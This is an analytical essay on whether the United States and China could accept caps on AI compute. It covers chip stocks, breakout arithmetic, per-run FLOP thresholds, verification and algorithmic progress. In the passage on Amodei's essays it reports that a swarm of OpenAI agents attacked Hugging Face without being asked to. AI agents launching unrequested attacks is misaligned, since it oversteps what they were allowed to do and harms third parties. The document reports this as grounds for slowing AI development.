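The United States has more compute than China under every plausible counting rule, but state media weakens the case that this gap matters by insisting that Chinese models have almost caught up. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. If Chinese developers can come that close with between a sixth and a thirteenth of the compute, freezing the compute gap wouldn't preserve an equally large gap in capability. A defender of the Chinese argument could answer that following takes fewer resources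 than leading, because a follower can copy published methods and distill stronger models. Test scores also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run.

Export controls clearly contributed to the gap. By the Institute for Progress's estimates, a single licensing decision, on the scaled-down Blackwell chip, could have changed the 2026 ratio of new American to new Chinese compute about eightfold. Beijing also bears some responsibility, since it discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Washington did allow. A freeze would preserve the gap whatever had caused it, but the history of export controls would make it seem unfair, because Washington would first have held China back and then asked it to sign an agreement to stay behind.

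Freezing both countries' compute stocks would preserve the gap between them, though an equal ceiling set high enough would let China close it. A freeze would hurt China's relative position only if the gap would otherwise have narrowed. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 allow a rough test. In three of its four cases, the gap narrows after 2027, so a freeze that year would leave China relatively worse off than open competition. In the fourth, which combines strict American enforcement with slow growth in Chinese chip production, the gap widens. A freeze would then keep China closer to the United States, although both countries would have less compute than without a cap. Epoch AI's forecasts for Huawei suggest that slow growth is more likely than fast. The freeze argument therefore depends on optimism about Chinese chip production, and a Chinese official who shared Epoch AI's view would have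 less reason to fear a cap.

The claim that second place is unacceptable is a value judgment, and "permanent" assumes that the cap never expires or changes. The argument also leaves out what China would gain from limits on American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger of an uncontrollable AI in an American company rushing out a new model under investor pressure, not in Chinese laboratories. If so, a cap might be worth having for Beijing even at an unfavorable ratio, because American companies are closest to creating that danger. This is a guess about the party's reasoning, but it fits the concern about loss of control in the Global Times editorial.

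### Chinese support for limits

Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. In the July speech he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He also wanted AI to advance with "both speed and stability," in the Oman Observer's English version. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts took the speech as a hint that China might restrict its own open-weight models if they became a security problem. The head of the Ministry of State Security has also called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, ABC News reported.

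None of this commits China to slowing down. Xi described control as something to build alongside development, and a government can require monitoring and emergency plans without imposing any size limit. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many different senses, so people who use the same phrase may disagree about the danger.

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further than their government. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, met Western researchers in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They signed a joint statement proposing red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval. The signers also wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of compute or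 capability. Developers could still exceed those thresholds after registering, so this wouldn't be a cap. But an inspector would need much the same information to enforce a per-run limit, and these scientists saw no conflict between providing it and China's right to develop.

### Has China rejected an equal cap?

In September, Chinese commentators rejected an essay's proposal to combine a slowdown with tighter chip controls. The essay's author wanted a larger American lead. Nobody offered the commentators an equal cap on compute. If Washington offered one and also lifted its chip controls, that would answer some of their objections better than others.

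| Objection | Made by | Would an equal ceiling without chip controls answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington wants a monopoly on computing power | Commerce ministry | Mostly |
| Any rules must bind American companies equally | China Central Television | Yes |
| The plan combines cooperation with containment | Xiang Ligang | Yes |
| The American companies will not really slow down | Ma Jihua | Only with inspections |
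| Development should come before particular worries | Gao Wen | Only if the ceiling left China ample room to grow |
| Evidence and markets should set the pace | Gong Ke | No |
| Chinese laboratories should speed up | Eric Xu | Only if the ceiling left China ample room to grow |

The objections that an equal ceiling would answer come from the Chinese government and state media, while those it might not answer come from an adviser, a strategist and a chip company. Beijing could therefore accept an equal ceiling without contradicting its own objections, but it has not promised to. Its officials may be saying little because they are waiting to see whether the proposal becomes serious.

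The chip controls matter even if the ceilings are equal. If both countries could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, but China could neither buy advanced chips nor make enough of its own, it could not reach its ceiling. The actual ratio of American to Chinese compute would stay close to today's until Chinese factories improved. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, raised the same difficulty about cooperation in general, asking in the ABC News report what cooperation would look like while Washington restricts China's access to frontier compute.

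An equal cap would also burden the two countries unequally. If chips are counted by location, a cap at China's present level would force the United States to give up about six of every seven chips it has, while China would give up none. A cap at the American level would stop the growth of American computing power at once but would not constrain China for years. If Beijing demands rules that are "equally effective," it could mean the same cap or the same burden, and the difference would matter a great deal to Washington.

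China has faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, turned down an American invitation to three-way talks with Russia, but said China would gladly take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. Fu added that this was not going to happen. A Chinese diplomat could give the same answer about compute whether China sincerely wanted equality or did not want a limit at all.

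Washington could learn more by offering an equal compute cap and some relief from the chip controls. No American official appears to have suggested this. Trump said in mid-September that he wanted to keep the lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins," according to The Straits Times.

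## The American argument that China would win when the limits end

Americans who oppose slowing AI often warn that doing so would let China win the race. Applied to a compute cap, their argument is that the United States has far more AI compute than China, and a cap would stop it from using that advantage. Meanwhile, China would keep adding latent capacity, meaning the chip factories, power supply, designs and skills that the cap didn't restrict. When the cap expired or collapsed, China would turn this capacity into working AI compute faster than the United States could, and would pull ahead.

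No prominent American official appears to have made the whole argument in public. The usual objection is shorter and concerns a pause that would bind only American companies.

### What American officials have said

Treasury Secretary Bessent talks mainly about the stakes. In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In April he put the American lead at only three to six months (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). But his stated reason for refusing to pause was that the Chinese would not pause either. A treaty that bound China, with inspections good enough to satisfy him, would remove that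 reason.

House Speaker Mike Johnson objected to a moratorium imposed by Congress. He told CNN on September 13 that "China will overlap us," according to *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026). Two days later he said that companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). This is a little odd, because a voluntary slowdown would shrink America's lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Perhaps he expects companies to speed up again when China gets close, which a law might not let them do. He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI but thought Trump and Xi needed to "make commitments to one another," so he did not rule out every kind of agreement.

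Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a November report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. Like Johnson and Bessent, he was defending the current American lead, and none of these remarks addresses what China might build during an agreement.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has come closest to warning about Chinese industry. Clark (2025) told a House committee that without strong export controls, the infrastructure for training leading models could move overseas, as the production of solar panels and batteries had. Chinese companies came to dominate both industries by building enormous factories and cutting costs. Clark wanted tighter controls on chips and was not discussing a cap, but anyone defending the full argument would need his comparison. Its weak point is that China could buy or make the machines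 for producing solar panels, while American and allied export controls deny it the best machines for producing chips.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei wants to slow down but also fears a Chinese lead, so he has had to say how much America can slow down without letting China get ahead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with similar motives could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months.

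He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones where possible, with serious attention to verification. Companies would still train models under this plan but spend longer making each one safe. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

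*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, a hostile commentary (Shultz, 2026), quotes Amodei as saying that a slowdown among democracies is "limited by the lead" American companies hold over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slowed by more than that, he argued, "unpaced" projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Amodei said he agreed with Bessent about the danger. He expected such projects to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, he wrote, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

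So Amodei treats the American lead as time available for a slowdown. He wants a year or two, but if Bessent's figure is right, the lead is only three to six months. To lengthen it, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling, remote access and unauthorized distillation. In Anthropic's own scenarios for 2028, tight controls produce an American lead of 12 to 24 months, about as long as he wants. Chinese critics called it contradictory to ask for cooperation and containment together, but in his plan containment provides the time for the part of the slowdown that China does not join.

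The word "unpaced" means that Amodei's limit applies when American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. If a verified agreement, such as a cap, slowed both, the American lead would no longer limit how long the slowdown could last, at least while the agreement held.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt more firmly, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He repeats that the United States should pursue coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls." He also goes into more detail about American law, outlining federal legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed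 limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and China did not slow down, a lead of three to six months would last for one to three generations of models.

Amodei thinks America has room for such precautions. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his answer on China as saying that Washington has other ways to restrain China, that it must balance the fear of China against the need for safety, and that its advantage is large enough to allow reasonable care. Amodei backed three bills to tighten chip controls. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that in December he went somewhat further, saying a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major powers joined, though he doubted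 it would last.

Amodei therefore accepts more of the American argument than the officials do. He believes that the present lead is valuable, that China would pull ahead if America slowed too much on its own, and that a joint halt might collapse. He has not argued that China would use a joint halt to build capacity and win afterwards.

His critics mostly attack his claim about the stakes. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a better model turns into military dominance when someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories and supply the energy for the drones. That is a fair objection to treating a lead in models as decisive, but China is strongest in these areas and could probably put a lead in AI to military use quickly. Another commentary, *America First*, asks whether the United States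 could pace AI alone, since it holds that no other country can produce a frontier model. That view is hard to reconcile with Bessent's estimate of a three-to-six-month lead. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, leave open whether China would gain ground during an American slowdown or would face similar trade-offs over safety.

### A model of breakout

The step that the officials leave out, what happens after a cap ends, is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Let S_US and S_CN be the two countries' stocks of AI compute on the day the cap ends, and let F_US and F_CN be the amounts they can add each year from then on. China draws level after

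years to parity = (S_US − S_CN) / (F_CN − F_US)

and overtakes immediately afterwards, provided F_CN is larger than F_US. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. With stocks of 7 and 1 and yearly additions of 3 and 5, a gap of 6 closes by 2 a year. Parity takes three years, when each country has 16.

If China adds only 2 a year, it never catches up, because the gap grows by 1 every year. The ratio still falls, from 7:1 to about 2.3:1 after three years, so China could get much closer in relative terms without ever being ahead. The result is very sensitive to the difference between the two countries' annual additions. Parity takes six years if China adds 4 a year, and twelve if it adds 3.5.

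The formula doesn't show whether the cap caused China to overtake the United States, because China might have done so anyway. The table compares open competition with a three-year cap that starts at year 0 and freezes both stocks at 7 and 1. During the cap, "can add" means capacity that is ready but unused.

| Case | US can add per year, years 1–3 / later | China can add per year, years 1–3 / later | Parity without a cap | Parity with the cap |
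|---|---|---|---|---|
| China starts slow and becomes faster | 3 / 3 | 1 / 5 | Year 9 | Year 6 |
| China is faster from the start | 3 / 3 | 5 / 5 | Year 3 | Year 6 |
| China stays slower | 3 / 3 | 2 / 2 | Never | Never |
| Both expand, and the US stays faster | 3 / 6 | 1 / 5 | Never | Never |

The cap brings parity forward only if China builds more slowly than the United States at first and faster later. In open competition, the United States would widen its lead from 6 units to 12 in the first three years. The cap prevents that gain but doesn't slow China's later building. If China can already build faster than the United States, the cap protects the American lead by delaying parity by three years. By this arithmetic, an American who believes China is already adding AI compute faster than the United States should welcome a freeze.

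So the argument depends on two forecasts both being right: that America would build faster while the cap was in force, and that China would build faster after it ended.

Chinese stockpiles would shorten the wait for parity. If China had 2 units of finished chips in a warehouse on the day the cap ended, the gap would be 4 and parity would take two years. American stockpiles would lengthen the wait in the same way. A cap that counted only installed chips would give both countries a reason to stockpile, so inspectors would need to count chips when they leave the factory.

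### Fast building and fast chip production

The amount of compute each country can add in a year depends on its scarcest input. If a country can get chips for 2 units of compute and has power and buildings for 20, it adds 2. More power plants would not help until it got more chips. China's general building speed is therefore a poor guide to its output of advanced chips, which discussions of that speed often overlook.

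The American worry about electricity has a solid basis. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and in recent years has added several times as much generating capacity annually. It now installs hundreds of gigawatts a year. Much of that is solar and wind, which produce well below their rated power on average, but the additions still far exceed what Chinese AI chips need. Huawei's whole output for 2026 would draw only 2.6 gigawatts, even at 3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is about double the figure for an H100 and its cooling.

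China probably also has an advantage in construction, at least in getting permission to build. American state lawmakers are introducing restrictions on data centers at a record pace, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), as residents object to electricity costs, water use and noise. In Pennsylvania, developers seeking state permits must now make binding commitments on matters such as energy prices and the environment, and get local approval before the state reviews their applications. Bauschard cites estimates that the United States still has more than ten times as many data centers as China, though sources define a data center differently and a count ignores size.

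The argument is weakest on chips. Nvidia's output in 2026 should be about 26 times Huawei's in H100-equivalents. If Huawei doubled its output every year, it would need almost five years to reach Nvidia's 2026 level. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory suppliers to fall well short of that pace over the next two years. Even in Rhodium's fast-production cases, the United States has three to five times as much compute as China in 2030. A new chip factory takes years to build, and its engineers need more time to raise the share of chips that work. When a two-year cap ended, China could have the power and data center buildings ready but still have few advanced chips to put in them.

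Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says that limited capital, as well as export controls, holds back Chinese laboratories. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China has no equivalent to the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on data centers. The prospect of winning after a cap might persuade Beijing to spend far more, but money alone would not quickly replace the foreign machines and memory that China lacks.

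China's yearly additions also include foreign chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites Institute for Progress research finding that rented foreign capacity supplies a quarter of China's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that smuggled chips made up a third of the compute inside China at the end of 2025. If both figures are right, about half the compute available to Chinese companies is rented or smuggled. According to the same article, American regulators have cleared almost 900,000 advanced chips for sale to Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, though Chinese companies have ordered few H200s.

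Washington can influence all of this supply, though it has the least influence over smuggling. Over the next few years, Chinese additions would exceed American ones soonest if Washington sold China the chips, as in the Institute for Progress's most aggressive export scenario. Selling chip-making equipment would act more slowly, but its effect would last longer, because each machine adds to China's yearly chip output for as long as it runs. Amodei's request to withhold equipment is therefore more relevant to a breakout than his request to withhold chips, especially if the cap is long.

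### American latent capacity

A cap on installed chips would also let American suppliers prepare. Nvidia could keep designing better chips, utilities could build substations, and developers could get permits for sites and finish the buildings. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, could keep improving its factories while making chips for phones and computers. When the cap ended, American companies would start from a much higher rate of production and could install newer designs than they had when it began.

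American preparation would have to concentrate on power and sites, which are in short supply. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Congress ensure developers can build data centers in America, and that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. These recommendations complement each other, because a government with spare sites and power ready would have less to fear from an agreement's collapse and would find it easier to sign one.

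But much of this capacity is in Taiwan. Clark told the committee that 90% of the world's most advanced chips come from outside the United States, and that America's share of all chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. If a cap collapsed during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might lose most of its supply of new AI chips while Huawei's suppliers kept working. Chinese additions could then exceed American ones even if Chinese factories had not improved much. The same danger exists without a cap, but several years of one would leave the United States with a smaller stock of chips to use in such a crisis.

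A cap would also discourage American investment in new data centers. American companies build them because they expect customers, and investors would have little reason to fund buildings that couldn't be filled with chips. The Chinese government can order banks and state companies to keep building anyway. This is the most plausible way for China to pull ahead when the limits end, because it would only need to keep spending after American investors had stopped, even if its engineers were no better than American ones.

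Washington could respond by paying to keep capacity ready, as it already pays to keep some weapons factories open. Much of the relevant capacity would survive without a subsidy, because power plants and ordinary chip factories have other customers in both countries. But a Chinese factory making advanced AI chips would improve more slowly without AI orders, because engineers improve a production process by running it at volume. The state could keep up the volume by buying chips that nobody could install, but inspectors should notice purchases on that scale.

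Negotiators could also bring some latent capacity under the cap. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes an agreement with China to limit how many gigawatts of additional data centers each country can build. That would restrict the empty halls and their power connections, which China could build fastest. It would not limit chip factories, which matter more to how quickly China could break out. Limiting those factories would worry Beijing much more, since they also make chips for its phones, cars and weapons.

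## Limits on each training run compared with limits on national chip stocks

The fear that a cap would freeze the American lead and the fear that it would help China catch up are both about how many chips each country holds. Most published proposals would instead limit the compute used in each training run and let both countries keep their chips. Such a limit could close the gap between American and Chinese models while the gap in total compute grew.

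The table compares five designs for a case in which the United States starts with seven times as many chips as China and has trained larger models.

| Design | Whom it binds first | Compute gap | Gap in model ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run limit | The United States, if the limit is above China's largest run | Changes as it would without a cap | Narrows as China approaches the limit |
| Freeze of national stocks | Both at once | Stays at 7:1 | Probably persists |
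| Equal national stocks | The United States, unless the ceiling is far above its stock | Closes as fast as China can get chips | Narrows with the compute gap |
| Equal limit on percentage growth | Whichever country is growing faster | Stays at 7:1 if both grow at the limit | Probably persists |
| Speed limit on each computing cluster | The country with the fastest clusters | Changes as it would without a cap | Narrows, if clusters cannot work together |

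Under a freeze, American developers could put seven times as much compute as Chinese developers into a run of any given length, so Chinese developers would need seven times as long to match an American run. That would be tolerable if the American run took two weeks, but if it took six months, the Chinese run would take three and a half years.

A limit on percentage growth can preserve the ratio between the two countries' chip stocks, just as a freeze would. If both countries expand by the maximum of 50% a year, stocks of 7 and 1 become 23.6 and 3.4 after three years. The ratio is still seven, and the difference has grown from 6 units to about 20. China could catch up only if American companies expanded their stocks more slowly than the limit allowed. Negotiators who wanted convergence could instead let each country add the same number of chips. If each added one unit a year, stocks of 7 and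 1 would become 13 and 7 after six years, a ratio below two.

A speed limit on clusters makes large training runs slow. A cluster rated at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s has about 10,000 H100s and, running at 40% of that speed, would take almost eight years to perform 10²⁷ operations. The United States could have seven times as many clusters as China, but none could be faster than a Chinese cluster at the limit. This equality would disappear if American developers could spread one run over seven clusters, which is getting easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind research in which training across distant groups of chips used about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed and produced comparable results.

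### Thresholds in published proposals

Bans on large training runs have been discussed for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. In July 2026, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) surveyed eight later proposals, four of which had numerical thresholds.

The strictest of the four is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The loosest are *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *How to not build AGI*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*. The figures for *A Narrow Path* come from the survey.

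| Proposal | Upper limit on training | Oversight starts at | Limit on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | More than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the survey | None listed | None listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (license) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, with a license from 10¹⁷ |
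| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (reporting) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for model outputs, with reporting from 10¹⁸ |

Koopmanschap and Barten's survey describes two proposals differently from the original texts. They treat 10²⁵ FLOP as a ban in the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues. In their section on thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the survey may reflect what the earlier one was meant to say. Koopmanschap and Barten also call Aguirre's 10²⁵ a licensing threshold, while Keep the Future Human asks developers to report at that level and ties licenses to capability. Aguirre's speed limit applies to the computing that produces a model's outputs, so it would restrict the use of models and not the clusters that train them.

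None of these thresholds caps a country's total stock of chips, which is what worries people in both countries. Two of the eight proposals include caps on chip production, which would slow the growth of stocks, but the other published limits would not affect them.

Which developers a per-run limit constrains depends on how high it is set. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the largest training runs probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025 and that compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer goes from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about 1.4 years, so the leading American companies may already be near or above the looser limits. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would constrain both countries at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

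MIRI chose such a low figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares this to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance. MIRI also assumed that the agreement would take effect a year or two later, when better methods would let developers do more with 10²⁴ operations. A commenter on MIRI's post thought regulators would find the figure extreme, since the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for high-risk general models at 10²⁵ and a California law defines frontier models at 10²⁶. Those laws give developers extra duties but do not forbid larger runs.

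Scher and colleagues count the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their draft, but in one respect the draft would preserve that lead. It lets people keep using existing models, the largest of which, presumably American, took more than 100 times the new limit to train. No Chinese company could legally train a rival from scratch, and the draft also restricts the research that might let a smaller run do as well. A per-run limit above China's largest run lets China catch up. But if the limit is far below the compute used to train existing American models, and those models are exempt, it could lock in the American lead, so the Chinese fear applies to per-run limits too.

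### What seven times as many chips would buy

Under a per-run limit, a country with more chips can finish the largest permitted run sooner. In the example, the limit is 10²⁷ FLOP, and one country has a million chips while the other has seven million. Each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s, about 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed.

| Chips | Time for one run at the limit | Runs at the limit per year | Time for a 10²⁸ run if the limit ended |
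|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 29 days | 13 | 289 days |
| 7 million | 4 days | 88 | 41 days |

A country with more chips could do more training runs and finish each one sooner, but the limit on the size of each run would stay the same. The figures are extreme because they assume that each country uses every chip for a single run and serves no customers in the meantime. Money would also limit the number of runs. MIRI estimates that 10²⁴ operations cost around $1 million, which implies about $1 billion for 10²⁷.

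Extra runs would still be useful. A developer with 88 runs could try riskier methods, train separate models for programming and biology, or train several models and keep the best. It could also train one model at the limit and use it to generate training data for another. If the treaty counted only the operations in the last run, the country with more chips could put far more than 10²⁷ operations into a series of models trained this way.

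Aguirre's proposal, Keep the Future Human, counts data preparation and fine-tuning toward a model's total, along with the computing behind any AI system that produced the data. This would close the loophole for the country with more chips, but it would also restrict distillation, which Chinese developers have used to keep up. A Chinese company that trained a model on the outputs of an American model already at the limit would exceed the limit, because the American model's computing would count toward the new model's total. China's commerce ministry has defended distillation as a way to narrow the development gap, so it would probably dislike the rule, while American negotiators would probably like it.

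The last column of the table bears on the American fear. Unlike a freeze on stocks, a per-run limit would let American companies keep adding chips, and when it ended they could immediately start much larger runs. As long as the United States had more chips than China, it would break out sooner. China would gain that advantage only if it overtook the United States in chips during the agreement, which the agreement would neither cause nor prevent.

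A per-run limit is harder to check than a stock cap, because inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Each data center keeps a record of its work, and inspectors confirm the entries, for example by repeating some of the jobs. The data center then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

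In this example, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 690 million chip-hours, which is 8% of what China's million chips supply in a year and about 1% of what America's seven million supply. To rule out a hidden run of that size, American inspectors would have to account for 92% of the chip-hours in China, and Chinese inspectors would have to account for 99% of those in America. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, both would have to account for more than 99.99%.

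The risk of hidden clusters is another reason to set a high limit. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other sources can reveal most unconcealed facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. In one test they cite, a program that looks for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s draw, and missed every smaller one. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would break a 10²⁴ limit in three days but would need almost eight years to break a 10²⁷ limit. A government that tried to conceal a cluster might hide 100,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁷ in under ten months.

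The treaty would also have to define what counts as an operation. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s per chip, two and a half times the rate in the example. An H100 can work that fast with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. If the treaty counted every operation equally regardless of precision, developers would have a reason to use the most precise arithmetic that still ran quickly, because they would get more out of each permitted operation.

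### How soon China could reach the limit

If a country's largest training run is C operations, the limit is L, and its runs grow by a factor of g each year, it reaches the limit after

years = ln(L ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)

If a country's largest training run uses 10²⁶ FLOP and that figure grows fourfold a year, it reaches 10²⁷ in about 1.7 years. If it doubles each year instead, it takes about 3.3 years. Starting from 10²⁵ with fourfold growth also takes about 3.3 years. These starting points are illustrative, and the actual time depends on how large China's biggest run is when the limit takes effect.

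Suppose American developers' runs are at the limit when China's are at 10²⁶, a tenth of the limit. Without a limit, if both countries' runs grew fourfold a year, the American ones would stay ten times as large. With the limit, the American runs would stop growing, and China would catch up in 1.7 years at the same growth rate.

Chinese companies probably have enough chips for this already. They owned about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones, and a quarter of those could perform 10²⁷ operations in about two months at the speed in the example. In practice it would be harder, because the chips are spread across many companies and locations, most are used for other work, and Huawei's chips perform below their specifications. But Beijing could probably solve these organizational and engineering problems sooner than it could build a chip industry to rival Nvidia's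 suppliers.

A per-run limit of 10²⁷ would therefore end America's advantage in the size of training runs within a few years but leave its advantage in the number of chips intact. This is roughly the opposite of what many in China fear from a cap. An American negotiator should object to the limit much more if they think the lead consists of having the best model than if they think it consists of having the most compute.

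### Better methods raise the ceiling

How fast the capability ceiling rises under a fixed limit depends on how fast methods improve. If the operations needed for a given performance fall by a factor of a each year, then after t years a run at the limit is worth

equivalent compute = limit × aᵗ

measured by what the methods of the first day would have needed. Estimates of a vary widely.

A common starting point is the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that the training compute needed for a given performance had been falling by a factor of almost three each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that progress to individual innovations and could account for efficiency gains of about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, compared models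 by their benchmark results and got a median estimate of about tenfold a year, with individual estimates from twofold to 400-fold, but they had little data and called the method quite unreliable.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute | Years until a model that needs ten times the limit fits under it |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 3.1 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 |
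| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10-fold (median) | 1.0 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, 2.5-fold a year with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, based on four measurements pooled in October. Its most important measurement is the cost of running, rather than training, a model at a fixed level of performance, which fell 3.2-fold a year after allowing for better hardware. A per-run limit would let both countries keep that gain, but the gain does not show directly how fast the ceiling on training would rise.

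Post-training, the training a model gets after its main run, also raises the capability developers can reach under a per-run limit. For example, a model may practice on problems with answers that a computer can check. Developers used post-training to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimated that switching to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though such models cost much more to run. A change of that size would make a 10²⁷ limit equivalent to one of 10²⁸.

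A treaty that counted only the main training run would let developers keep improving old models without limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore cap post-training separately at 10²³ FLOP. This cap matters most for existing models that exceed the limit on the main run, most of them presumably American, because developers could otherwise keep improving them while nobody could train a new model with as much compute.

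Negotiators could try to hold the permitted level of ability constant by lowering the limit as methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest an expert panel that would cut the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than before. If methods improved threefold a year, the panel would have to cut a limit of 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ in a little over six years. By then a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in three days. The panel would also need to know about the improvements, and developers would have good reason to hide a discovery they expected to lower their limit.

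### Does research favor the country with more compute?

Researchers need chips to run experiments that test new methods. If each discovery takes a lot of compute, the United States would improve its methods faster under any cap that left it with more chips than China, and its models would pull ahead even if both countries' training runs were the same size.

Published research suggests that inventing new AI methods takes fairly little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute each original paper used. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used one machine with eight much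 older chips. Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's draft treaty, concluded that compute caps alone probably would not slow such progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably would not slow it in rival countries either.

The catalogue leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and anything the leading companies have kept secret. The compute needed for a typical innovation also grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. China has plenty of clusters that size. A per-run limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would permit almost any experiment of this kind, and even under a freeze Chinese companies could run many of them.

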